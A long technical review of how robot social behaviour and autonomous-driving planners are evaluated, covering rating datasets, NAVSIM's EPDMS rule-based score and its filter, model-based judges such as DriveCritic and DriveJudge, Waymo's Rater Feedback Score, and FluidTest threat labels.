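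This is a problem for the larger datasets that followed, because they have fewer ratings per scene. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension called MannersDB+, which covers nine actions and has 1,000 scenes for each of three robots. *StARS* (2026), which uses MannersDB+ to model individual preferences, reports 9,238 annotations from 444 people, or about three per scene. If these ratings vary as much as the original ones, the reliability of a three-person average would be about 0.58 for vacuuming and 0.13 for carrying drinks, by a standard formula. A developer could reasonably train a robot on the vacuuming average, but the average for carrying drinks would be mostly noise.

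*Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) combines MannersDB+ with OfficeDB, which adds five office settings, including a hallway and a meeting room. In its motivating example, a group of people close together at home may be at a party, where a robot could offer food or start a conversation, but in an office they may be in a meeting, where either would be disruptive. The researchers report that raters judged some actions appropriate more often in certain rooms than in others, but they don't give the size of the difference for each action.

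They trained a model that processes the room and the people separately before combining the two. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the human averages. A version that used the whole image reached 0.53, so separating the room from the people helped only slightly. Three vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, scored between −0.16 and 0.22 without any training on the task. These were small models, so their results are weak evidence of what the best current ones could do. Each human average came from about three ratings, which makes it hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the model.

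### What a crowd adds

There is less evidence for the effect of crowding than for the effect of speed. In MANNERS-DB, the number of people in the room barely correlated with how appropriate most actions were. Only intrusive actions, such as vacuuming and mopping, became noticeably less appropriate as the room filled up.

People close to the robot mattered more than those farther away. In SocNavData2026, the largest number of people within 0.4 metres of the robot at any time had a correlation of −0.415 with the human score. The correlation weakened to −0.303 for people within 0.6 metres and −0.253 for those within 0.8 metres. A count of everyone in the room is therefore a poor substitute for a count of the people the robot passes closely. Neither study isolates the effect of density, however, because a robot with several people within 0.4 metres has also come very close to each of them.

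Crowds may also change which rules people expect a machine to follow. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, showed 116 people sketches of a driverless golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. Those who imagined themselves as pedestrians had no clear preference for which side the cart passed a lone walker on. When a stream of people was walking the same way as the cart, these participants wanted it to keep left, mostly because faster traffic keeps left on North American roads. If the crowd blocked the cart's way, following the flow felt safer than asking people to move. When a child was running about, participants found stopping completely safer and more intelligent than steering around the child.

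The answers also depended on which role people imagined themselves in. When the cart was stuck behind one walker, most people imagining themselves as passengers wanted it to wait. Those imagining themselves as the walker mostly chose to step aside, often because they disliked having a cart behind them. Waiting could therefore please the passengers but make the walker anxious. The study used sketches, which can't convey speed or noise, and the researchers caution that people might answer differently in real encounters.

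The purposes of people in a crowd can change which robot strategy works best. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *PopNavShift*. They had a language model answer as 600 fictional people to questions about meeting a robot, then turned the answers into walking speeds, preferred clearances and willingness to yield. They compared three robot strategies: reacting late, pulling aside early to wait, and sharing the work of avoidance with the pedestrian.

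Their simulations covered densities of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20 people per square metre. Even the highest gives each person five square metres, which is far less crowded than a packed station. Tan and colleagues report the effect of the available width, which also determines how much room people have to get out of the way. Depending on which population the robot met, the average delay to pedestrians varied by 2.23 seconds in spaces 1.8 metres wide, but by only 0.50 seconds in spaces 4.2 metres wide. Part of this difference came from robots that failed to finish in narrow spaces, and without those cases the variation no longer shrank steadily as width increased.

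Tan and colleagues gave a deadline to 202 synthetic pedestrians who had been in little or no hurry, and changed nothing else about them. This reversed which of two strategies did better in 8.6% of comparisons based on the robot's travel time, and in 22.4% of those based on the average delay to pedestrians. With a deadline, pedestrians lost less time to robots that reacted late or shared the avoidance, but more to robots that pulled aside early. Delay is only one of the things that real pedestrians might mind, but if real crowds behave at all similarly, a developer who tests only with unhurried pedestrians could choose the wrong strategy for a station at rush hour.

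## Why do rule-based scores mark down good driving?

Asking people to rate every manoeuvre is slow and expensive, so developers of driving software mostly rely on rule-based scores, calculated by computer from fixed rules and thresholds. One of the most widely used is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) from NAVSIM, a public benchmark built on recordings of real city driving. It runs from 0 to 1, and the trained drivers in the recordings average only 0.90. They lose some points because of faulty data, but many for driving an experienced observer would call sensible, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle.

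### Four penalties and a weighted average

In each test, the driving software receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "left" or "straight", and plans a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that trajectory on a map of the recorded scene, with boxes representing other vehicles. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes how to score the result.

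The score starts with four hard penalties, for causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and running a red light. Each is 1 if the car kept the rule and 0 if it broke it, with 0.5 for milder cases of collision and wrong-way driving. The software multiplies the four, so a single zero makes the whole score zero.

It then multiplies the result by a weighted average of five sub-scores:

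- Time to collision (*T*, weight 5) is 1 if the car keeps a preset safety margin throughout.
- Progress (*P*, weight 5) is the distance the car covers, as a fraction of what a reference planner called PDM-Closed would cover.
- Lane keeping (*L*, weight 2) is 0 if the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Junctions don't count.
- History comfort (*H*, weight 2) is 1 if the plan continues smoothly from the car's recent motion.
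- Extended comfort (*E*, weight 2) is 1 if the plan is consistent with the one the software made just before it.

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{penalties} \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2L + 2H + 2E}{16}$$

Cao and colleagues set the weights using their own judgement. They gave lane keeping and extended comfort a weight of 2 because they considered them harder to satisfy but less critical. The lane rule has the sensible purpose of discouraging cars from lingering between lanes or hesitating after starting a lane change. It is more lenient than an earlier version by other researchers, which penalised even a momentary deviation.

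### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a delivery van has stopped at the side of the lane, and the reference planner would cover 20 metres in the next four seconds. One car moves 0.8 metres to the left, stays there for three seconds and covers 19 metres. Another keeps to the centre of the lane, rolls forward 13 metres and stops behind the van. Both drive smoothly and keep a safe margin, so all the hard penalties are 1 for both.

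| Sub-score | Weight | Passes the van | Waits behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 5 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Lane keeping | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| History comfort | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Extended comfort | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EPDMS | | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The car that waits scores higher, although the van's driver may be gone for ten minutes. Failing the lane rule lowers the score by 2/16, or 0.125, as much as losing 40% of the reference distance (8 metres here). The waiting car therefore scores higher if it rolls more than 11 metres before stopping, and lower if it rolls less. How far it rolls depends mostly on how far away the van was when the four seconds began. But whether it was right to pass depends on other things, such as whether the van is parked or queuing at a light, and whether anything is coming the other way.

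The mismatch is much larger if the van blocks more of the lane and the passing car has to enter the oncoming lane. The wrong-way penalty depends on the greatest distance the car's centre travels in the oncoming lane within any one second. Less than 2 metres leaves the score unchanged, 2 to 6 metres halves it, and 6 metres or more reduces it to zero. At 5 metres per second, the passing car would score 0.43. At 7 metres per second (about 16 mph), it would score zero, the same score it would get for running over a pedestrian.

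### Where human drivers lose points

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) applied EPDMS to the human drivers' own trajectories. They reasoned that if the score matched expert judgement, these expert drivers should get nearly full marks. The drivers averaged 0.92 on NAVSIM's training scenes and 0.90 on its test scenes. They almost never caused a collision or left the road. Their lowest sub-scores on the test scenes were lane keeping and progress, both at 0.87.

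Lane keeping is scored either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.87 means the drivers failed it in about one scene in eight. When Song and colleagues looked at low-scoring scenes, they found drivers moving over to leave room for something or slowing down out of caution.

With the weights above, the drivers lose about 4 of the 10 missing points (on a scale of 100) for falling short on progress, but only about 1.6 for lane keeping. The two comfort measures together account for about 1.5. Red lights account for nearly 3, even though the drivers averaged 0.97 on them, because each failure reduces the whole score for a scene to zero. Some of these failures are not the driver's fault. In one scene that Cao and colleagues describe, a truck hid the signal and the dataset recorded a green light as red.

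The lane rule therefore lowers the average score only slightly, though it can decide a comparison like the one with the van. The progress score lowers the average more, because the reference planner, PDM-Closed, ignores any reason to hold back that isn't in its map and boxes. PDM-Closed gets 100 out of 100 for progress on NAVSIM's public leaderboard because the benchmark measures every planner's progress against it. In the March 2026 version, it also had the lowest history comfort score of the eleven planners on the real scenes, at 87.7. A driver who covers less ground than PDM-Closed may just be driving more smoothly.

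### Excusing what the human driver also did

NAVSIM has a filter that addresses part of this complaint. If the human driver in the recording scored zero on a rule, the software gives every trajectory in the same scene full marks on that rule. The benchmark's documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, gives the example of briefly entering the oncoming lane to overtake an obstacle. The filter also corrects for labelling errors like the hidden traffic light, because the human driver appears to have run the same red light.

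If the human driver also moved over for the van, the filter solves the problem by raising the passing car's score to 0.98, while the waiting car stays at 0.89. But if the human driver waited, the passing car stays at 0.86, below the waiting car's 0.89. On many streets both choices would be acceptable, and a careful driver might pass on one day and wait on another. With the filter, the penalty for passing depends on what the driver did on the day NAVSIM recorded.

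The filter barely helps a driver who was right to slow down. It changes only scores of exactly zero, so a driver who covered half the reference distance keeps a progress score of 0.5. *DriveWLA* (2026), which describes the corrected version of NAVSIM's software, does not include extended comfort among the sub-scores the filter can change.

The filter recovers a little under half of the human drivers' missing points. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists the drivers' sub-scores after filtering. Lane keeping and red lights have risen to 100, but progress is still only 87.4. The formula combines these sub-scores into a total of about 94 out of 100, and most of the points still missing are for progress. The paper's table gives the total as 90.3, probably because Li, Chang and colleagues used the original software,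 which applied the filter incorrectly. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports results from before and after the software was fixed, and its planner's score rose from 86.4 to 89.9 although its driving had not changed.

The filter can also excuse too much, because it waives the rule for the whole scene and not just for the manoeuvre the human made. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured this in labels that developers use to train planners. The labels record how 16,384 candidate trajectories do on each rule in each of 103,288 scenes. The filter changed labels in 12.2% of the scenes, mostly for lane keeping. In the typical scene where it waived the lane rule, 14,391 of the candidates had failed that rule, and the filter passed them all. At their farthest, the excused trajectories were a median of 6.1 metres from the centre of the route, well over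 the width of a lane. So when a human driver moves over by less than a metre for a van, the filter can excuse a trajectory that ends up on the far side of the road, although the hard penalties may still penalise it.

These labels affect how planners drive. Guo and colleagues continued training an existing planner, once with the published labels and once with the failures restored. In scenes where the filter had waived a rule, the planner trained on the restored labels scored 2.5 to 3.5 points higher on lane keeping, but its successive plans were less consistent. Overall EPDMS showed no clear difference between the two versions.

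Cao and colleagues warn that human driving is not always a gold standard and that their filter may hide important failures. If the human driver actually ran a red light, the filter also excuses any planner that runs it.

### Asking a model which trajectory is better

Song and colleagues wanted a judge that could take the scene into account without depending on what one driver had done. They built a dataset of 5,730 pairs of trajectories, one from the human driver and the other from a fixed list of alternatives. In some pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other left it but made more progress. In the rest, the two scored the same except that the alternative made more progress. An expert chose the better trajectory in each of the test set's 1,166 pairs.

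The expert preferred the human trajectory in 608 of the 663 lane-against-progress pairs (91.7%). The human left the lane in some of these pairs and stayed in it in others, so neither choice was always right. In the progress-only pairs, the expert preferred the human trajectory in 304 of 503 (60.4%). The expert's preference was much less predictable in these pairs, where a driver who holds back may be showing good judgement or merely being slow.

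EPDMS gave the preferred trajectory the higher score in only 41.4% of the test pairs, which is worse than chance. Much of this follows from how Song and colleagues chose the pairs. In a progress-only pair, the alternative scores higher than the human on progress and the same on everything else, so EPDMS always ranks the alternative higher. It can therefore be right in at most 39.6% of these pairs, however well it does on ordinary roads.

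To do better, Song and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to compare the trajectories. Its inputs are three camera views, an overhead map showing both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for lane keeping and progress. Its choice matched the expert's on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. Newer general models might do better than GPT-5.

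The expert was the paper's main author, who labelled the entire test set and discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge. The 76% therefore measures agreement with one person on the clearer cases. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between raters. The progress-only pairs split so evenly that a second expert might well have disagreed with many of their labels.

Always choosing the human's trajectory would also have beaten the model, with the right answer in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78.2%). The model's input didn't identify the human's trajectory, but a basic measure of distance from the recorded path would have achieved the same score without any understanding of the scene. The model may have learned a version of this shortcut, because its training labels were based on the assumption that the human was right in every lane-against-progress pair. Its advantage is that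 it can judge a scene without a human trajectory for comparison, but this test doesn't show how well it does that.

### Letting a model choose the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark each of seven rules as useful or questionable for the scene. Ordinary software then calculates the score from the useful ones. If the model sets aside lane keeping in the van example, the weights add up to 14 instead of 16. The passing car then scores 13.75/14, or 0.98, and the waiting car 12.25/14, or 0.88. This has much the same effect as NAVSIM's filter, but it doesn't require a human driver to have passed the van first.

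To train and test the model, Sun and colleagues searched a large collection of driving recordings for moments when the human driver scored badly on the rules. They asked annotators, "Does the driving behavior follow reasonable driving practices under the current scene context?" This produced 33,577 two-second samples, and the annotators judged 15.3% of them unreasonable. The test set has 1,083 samples, 23.3% of them unreasonable.

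The main result is an AUC (area under the curve) of 78.9 for DriveJudge, compared with 57.7 for EPDMS. The AUC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen reasonable sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with a tie counted as half. Random guessing would give 50 and a perfect score would give 100, so EPDMS is only slightly better than guessing on these samples.

AUC is a better measure here than accuracy, because calling every sample reasonable would give an accuracy of 76.7%. GPT-5.4, scoring the samples directly, matched that accuracy at one cut-off, but its AUC was 48.6, so its scores were no better than random at telling good driving from bad. DriveJudge's best accuracy was 84.0%, a smaller improvement over calling every sample reasonable than one might expect from its AUC.

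The comparison with EPDMS favours DriveJudge because Sun and colleagues chose scenes in which the rules had scored the human driver low. Most of those drivers were reasonable, so EPDMS was bound to be wrong about most of them. This is a fair test of whether a judge can correct the rules' mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the rules make such mistakes in ordinary traffic, or whether DriveJudge introduces new ones where the rules were right.

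The human answers are also single labels. In the examples that Sun and colleagues give, crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck is reasonable, but driving in the oncoming lane for too long is not. A yes or no doesn't record how long would have been acceptable. AUC only measures whether reasonable samples score above unreasonable ones, so if DriveJudge gives one reasonable pass 0.7 and another 0.95, the test doesn't show that the second was better.

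Sun and colleagues inferred which rules applied from annotators' yes-or-no answers about whether the driving was reasonable. If an annotator called the driving reasonable, the researchers labelled any rule it scored badly on as irrelevant. If the annotator called it unreasonable, they kept every rule. When the trained model sets a rule aside, it may therefore be predicting that a person would approve of the driving overall, without identifying why the rule doesn't fit. The seven rules also don't cover traffic lights, so no selection of them could mark a driver down for running a red light, as one driver in the examples did.

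### The pairs that disappeared

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the pairs from DriveCritic, where it chose the preferred trajectory 82.8% of the time, against 76.3% for the DriveCritic model. They had first removed pairs they considered ambiguous, which reduced the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862. They say that in many of the removed pairs, both trajectories were safe and differed only slightly in progress, for example because one car crept forward while the other stood still.

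The totals suggest, however, that the removal was one-sided. It took out 304 pairs, exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the expert had preferred the slower human driver. If those were the pairs removed, the human trajectory would be the right answer in 608 of the remaining 862, or 70.53%. Sun and colleagues report the same figure for a measure that always favours the trajectory closest to the human's. The accuracy of EPDMS also rose from 41.4% to 56.5%, roughly as expected if it had got the 304 removed pairs wrong.

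This is an inference from the totals, which would otherwise be a surprising coincidence. If it is correct, the faster trajectory is the right answer in every progress-only pair that remains, so the 82.8% would not measure whether a judge can tell when a driver was right to hold back. The removed pairs were those where the right answer depended most on the situation, and they could have stayed in the test with a label such as "both acceptable".

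### The case for keeping fixed rules

Fixed rules have practical advantages that a model judge partly lacks. Anyone can check an EPDMS score by hand, as with the van, and see which threshold the car crossed. The same trajectory should also get the same score every time if everyone uses the same software. Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a standard numerical library can change the results. By contrast, the DriveCritic model changed its answer in 18% of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped only the order of the two trajectories.

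The amount of computation matters even more because developers use these scores for training as well as testing. Scoring 16,384 candidates in each of 103,288 scenes adds up to about 1.7 billion trajectories, which is practical with simple rules but would take a very large amount of computation with a vision-language model. Li and colleagues trained a planner entirely on such scores, without showing it what the human driver did in each scene. The planner did well on several benchmarks, including one in which the simulated scene responds to the car's driving.

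A planner trained on a score can also learn the score's faults. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the safety rules, their planner scored 63.3 out of 100 for progress, compared with 84.1 when they also rewarded progress and comfort. They also left out the human filter during training, so their planner lost points for leaving the lane centre even where the human driver had done so. A planner trained this way could plausibly learn to wait behind vans it should pass.

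Some evidence suggests that EPDMS measures driving quality overall. Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners and found that a two-stage version of the score explained about 80% of the variation in results from a longer, interactive simulation. But they had to leave out lane keeping, traffic lights and extended comfort because the simulator didn't support them. The simulator's own score is also rule-based, so the result doesn't show that either score agrees with people's judgments.

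DriveJudge itself provides some of the best evidence for fixed rules. Sun and colleagues used it to score eight planners on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes. All eight scored higher than they had under the rule-based EPDMS, but only two changed places in the ranking, by a margin of 0.001. EPDMS therefore seems to do nearly as well for choosing between planners on ordinary roads, though it is a poor guide to whether a car was right to leave its lane on a particular street.

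The rules also contribute a lot to DriveJudge's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues trained the smaller version of their model to score driving directly, without the rules, its AUC was 68.7, compared with 78.0 when it selected rules for software to apply. Vision-language models are still poor at measuring distances in a picture, whereas ordinary software can easily check whether a car is 0.5 metres off centre. The most promising design is therefore probably one in which software takes the measurements and a model selects the ones that matter. Alternatives include ranking the rules in advance, so that major rules override minor ones, and having people rate trajectories directly, as Waymo does for its benchmark.

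Letting a model choose the rules is a serious risk because, in DriveJudge's full formula, the model can switch off even the hard penalties, including the one for collisions. A penalty that is off counts as a pass. The model is instructed to treat collisions as critical whenever there is anything to hit, but the formula doesn't enforce this. A developer could keep the collision penalty always on and let the model decide only about rules that a good driver sometimes has reason to break, such as staying in the centre of the lane.

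## What happens when trained raters must give one number?

Waymo's benchmark for driving software replaces fixed rules with scores from trained human raters. Raters can recognise when a car was right to leave its lane, but EPDMS often doesn't account for this. However, the benchmark loses information in two steps. First, a rater reduces everything good and bad about a trajectory to a score out of ten. Software then uses that score to grade plans the rater never saw.

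The benchmark uses the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E), which contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, showing rare events such as a flock of birds in the road. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate that such events make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. They argue that rule-based scores suit these scenes badly because the position of a flock of birds is hard to mark and because a car may have to leave the road to avoid a crash. Another common measure, average distance from the recorded drive, counts every other reasonable response as an error.

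### Choosing three trajectories to rate

For each segment, a rater watches the whole recording to determine the right decision, then picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible on camera. The instructions also ask for a frame where the car has already begun to respond. Every trajectory starts from that moment, so raters can't lower a car's score for its approach speed, which was the point most in doubt in Santa Monica.

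A machine-learning model then generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes on a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. Raters choose three, at least one of which must be appropriate. The other two should represent different kinds of behaviour and may be worse.

This is close to recording a set of acceptable responses, because two quite different trajectories can both score highly. But the set has at most three members, all from the model's suggestions. If the best response was to stop with two wheels on the verge, and no candidate did that, raters could not score it.

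Raters can also play the recording forward to see how each trajectory would have fit with what other road users did next. This helps them judge gaps, but no driver knows what will happen next. The comparison also relies on other people behaving the same way whatever the car did. If a cyclist in the recording braked because the car was pulling out, a trajectory in which the car waits for the cyclist could look needlessly cautious.

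### Different faults with the same score

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The table applies these standard deductions to invented examples.

| Faults | Deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hits a pedestrian | 2 | 8 |
| Brakes for no reason and hesitates | 1 + 1 | 8 |
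| Reacts late and nearly hits a pedestrian | 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Turns illegally, brakes for no reason and hesitates | 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 |

A trajectory therefore loses as many points for a near-miss as for two minor annoyances, unless the rater deducts more. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so with the standard deductions, a trajectory with both a late reaction and a near-miss would still count as safe and feasible. The safety criterion also covers collisions, and the standard deduction for a collision is the same 2 points.

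The written rule lets raters deduct extra points when a trajectory has several faults, and they evidently do, since many of the third-ranked trajectories score below 6. The standard deductions for all five criteria add up to only 8, so a rater would have to use some discretion to give a 0 or 1. However, the rule doesn't mention extra deductions for one very serious fault. Xu and colleagues also don't report how well raters agreed, so it isn't clear whether two raters would deduct the same number of extra points for the same crash.

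### Scoring a plan that nobody rated

A developer who enters the benchmark submits a five-second plan for each scene. The software sees images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. Waymo then computes the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) by comparing the plan with the three rated trajectories, which serve as reference trajectories. It makes the comparison at two moments, 3 seconds and 5 seconds into the plan:

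$$\text{score} = s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{length}}}{\tau_{\text{length}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

Here *s* is the rater's score for the reference. The Δ terms are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from that reference, and the τ terms are the tolerances. A plan within both tolerances gets the score *s*. Outside them, the score falls by a factor of ten for each additional multiple of the tolerance.

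The basic tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, rising to 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They apply in full when the reference starts at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or more, are halved below 1.4 metres per second, and scale linearly between those speeds. Waymo's competition page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, explains that the lengthwise tolerance is generous because depth is difficult to judge from cameras.

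Suppose the reference has a score of 8 and starts at 6.2 metres per second, halfway between the two speeds. The tolerances are then 0.75 of their full size, which makes the lengthwise tolerance 3 metres at 3 seconds. A plan that is 4.5 metres off lengthwise at that point is off by 1.5 times the tolerance, so it scores 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.5. If it is back within tolerance at 5 seconds, it scores 8 there, and the average of the two scores is about 5.3. This assumes that neither of the other references is a better match.

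The formula uses the size of the error but not its direction. If there is a stopped lorry ahead, a plan that is 4.5 metres closer to it than the reference scores 5.3, and so does a plan that is 4.5 metres further back. The sideways tolerance in this example is 0.75 metres at 3 seconds, so a plan could leave a cyclist 0.7 metres less room than the reference does and lose no points.

The tolerances are also wide for a car that should be standing still. If the reference waits at a junction, a plan that creeps forward 2 metres in the first 3 seconds and 3.6 metres in the first 5 can still receive the full score. Whether this matters depends on whether the car was waiting well behind the line or was already partly in the path of crossing traffic.

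### A steep penalty that soon stops

The formula has a floor of 4 points. *FROST-Drive* (2026), which describes a planner tested on the benchmark, says RFS strongly emphasizes safety because the score falls exponentially outside the tolerance. The score does fall steeply, but it soon reaches the floor. A plan at 1.4 tolerances from a perfect reference at both moments scores about 4, and a plan that drives into a crowd can't score any lower. In one of Waymo's examples, all three references turn left while the software turns right, and the software gets 4.

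The published descriptions of RFS also differ in ways that change scores. Xu and colleagues take the highest score from any of the three references, average the scores at the two moments, and then apply the floor. Waymo's competition page and *NTR* (2026), another planner paper, use the closest reference instead, and *NTR* applies the floor at each moment before averaging. Under *NTR*'s method, the plan in the example above earns 4 at 3 seconds and 8 at 5 seconds, for an average of 6 instead of 5.3.

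When a plan falls between two references, its score can depend on whether the closest reference or the highest score is used. Suppose a plan is within tolerance of one reference rated 5 and 1.2 times the tolerance away from another rated 10. It scores 5 if the closest reference is used and 6.3 if the highest score is used.

These differences are large compared with the gaps between leading planners. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) listed the ten best published methods on Waymo's hidden test scenes, with scores from 7.84 to 8.079. The paper's own system set a new record of 8.135. Avoiding one two-point deduction in about 3% of scenes would produce the same 0.056-point gain over the previous best.

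### Has software caught up with the recorded drives?

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, scored the recorded drives on the 479 validation scenes, for which Waymo has released the ratings. The drives averaged 8.13. The best software now scores about the same on the test scenes, so RFS suggests that it drives roughly as well as the recorded cars, which were driven sometimes by people and sometimes by Waymo's own software.

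It is unclear why the recorded drives lose nearly 2 points. Some may contain faults that a rater would have marked down, and others may be good responses that didn't resemble any of the three references. The average doesn't separate these explanations, which have opposite implications for a developer whose software behaves like the recorded car.

Waymo's best evidence for RFS comes from a simulator. The supplementary material to the dataset's conference paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), describes a test in which the car followed "RFS-rated trajectories" while other road users reacted to it. The trajectory with the best RFS was also the best on the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, 82% of the time. The trajectory closest on average to the recorded drive was the best on those measures only 51% of the time.

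If the choice was between the three references in each scene, as the wording suggests, random guessing would succeed about a third of the time. The result would be good evidence that raters rank trajectories sensibly. It wouldn't test the tolerances, because a reference is always at zero distance from itself and so receives its rater's score. The simulator's measures are also fixed rules of the kind the same document calls ill-suited to rare scenes.

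### Training on the score

Developers also train software on RFS, as they do on EPDMS. Rowe and colleagues further trained their planner, Poutine, on the validation scenes with RFS as the reward. Its score on the hidden test rose from 7.91 to 7.99, and it came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge. Xu and colleagues cite Poutine's gains as evidence that training with a reward works best when the reward matches the benchmark's score.

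Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identify two ways a planner can exploit RFS. It can be in the right place at 3 and 5 seconds but drive badly in between, or it can learn to match whichever highly rated reference is easiest to copy. For training, they therefore checked the plan at every second and combined all three references, giving more weight to those that raters preferred.

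Even with these changes, part of the improvement seems to have come from learning particular scenes. The planner's ordinary RFS rose by 0.5 points on 100 scenes kept out of training, but by 1.3 on the full set, which includes the 338 scenes it trained on. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), warns more generally that planners trained on rewards may overfit to a metric's thresholds, and that preference labels depend on the instructions given to raters and on how the scene is framed.

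Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboard remains open, so developers still have a reason to pursue small gains in Rater Feedback Score (RFS).

### Asking whether a plan adds a threat

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried a different question on the same scenes. They showed raters a planner's trajectory next to the recorded one, which they call the expert's, and asked whether the planner's choice added any threat. Raters could answer yes, no or "not sure", an abstention meaning that the evidence doesn't allow a judgement.

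The method is called FluidTest. After raters give their answers, AI models propose which of 32 types of threat are present and check each one against a decision graph, a fixed sequence of questions about the evidence. People review the cases the models can't settle. The threat types draw on California's driver handbook and include failing to yield to a pedestrian, driving too fast for the conditions and drifting sideways for no reason. FluidTest's main measure is the no-additional-threat rate, the share of scenes in which a planner adds no threat.

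This approach fixes some of the problems with RFS. Raters look at the actual plan, so nobody has to assume it is as good as another trajectory a few metres away. They can see whether a deviation goes towards or away from a hazard. The final record also includes the type of threat.

Raters typically needed only five to seven seconds per scene, but some missed small deviations because they hadn't used the magnifier. In one such scene, the plan drifted towards a row of traffic cones.

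### What training did for agreement

Five people labelled Poutine's plans in 151 scenes. Three were researchers on the project, and their labels overlapped in 79% of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.71. Threats were common in these scenes, so chance alone was less likely to produce a high overlap than in a set of mostly safe clips. The other two raters agreed less well.

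Only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats and the reasoning behind the labels. The other two, though also researchers, began with noisier labels, much like the outsiders', and improved a lot once the instructions included more examples. Sun, Zheng and colleagues conclude that people can learn the task, but they didn't have time to train the two outsiders in the same way. They don't report a kappa from before the examples were added, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

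Training can raise agreement in two ways. The outsiders had trouble using a line drawn on a camera image to work out how the car would move, and practice should make anyone's judgement of this more accurate. The examples also taught raters to count any plausible future risk, however unlikely, as a threat. This is a choice about how cautious to be, and raters who learn the same choice will agree more even if most drivers would choose differently. A kappa of 0.71 among people who wrote or studied the instructions is therefore good evidence that the instructions are clear, but weaker evidence that the public would make the same judgements.

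Language models had similar difficulty without training on the human labels. A small version of ChatGPT 5.4 matched those labels only 50% of the time and found 8% of the threats. An even smaller model, Qwen3.5 4B, reached 83% after training, though on a very small test set.

The project's website, FluidTest, offers new raters a course, a test and a certificate. In June 2026 its public leaderboard was not yet fully running. Results from certified raters outside the project would be a much better test of whether the training works.

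### Perfect scores and added threats

FluidTest's results look alarming next to the RFS leaderboard. Poutine added a threat in 65% of scenes, RAP, another leading planner, in 51%, and the researchers' own planner, VMA, in 53%. The researchers had to reconstruct Poutine because the original code wasn't available, but their version's RFS of 7.89 was close to the original's.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues also sorted the scenes into ten bins by RFS. Even in the highest-scoring bin, 40% of plans added a threat. This is lower than any of the planners' overall rates, so RFS carries some information about threats. If the bins were equal in size, each held only about 15 scenes per planner, so a few different labels would change the percentage noticeably.

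The researchers describe three plans that received a perfect RFS of 10 but that they consider threatening. In one, VMA's plan turns left toward the edge of the road but still counts as a match for a good reference. They blame the distance formula, which they say can fail on sharp turns. This example is the clearest failure of the three because no rater approved of that plan.

The other two examples are real disagreements between people. In one, the recorded car yields to a cyclist, while both the planner and the reference go first. In the other, the recorded car stays still for five seconds, while the planner and the reference move slowly into a junction. Waymo's raters gave both references 10 out of 10 after seeing what the other road users did. FluidTest's raters thought the same behaviour added a threat, and they may well be right, particularly about the cyclist. But the recorded car's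 decision to wait doesn't prove that going was wrong.

### When a pointless drift counts as a threat

FluidTest's main measure has a problem similar to that of Waymo's scoring rules. It counts a scene as a failure whether the plan is about to hit somebody or drifts sideways for no reason. The table shows how often each planner failed, overall and on the most common groups of threats.

| | Poutine | VMA | RAP |
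|---|---|---|---|
| Any added threat | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| Driving quality | 33% | 28% | 29% |
| Collision | 17% | 16% | 9% |
| Priority | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Sideways position | 3% | 3% | 2% |

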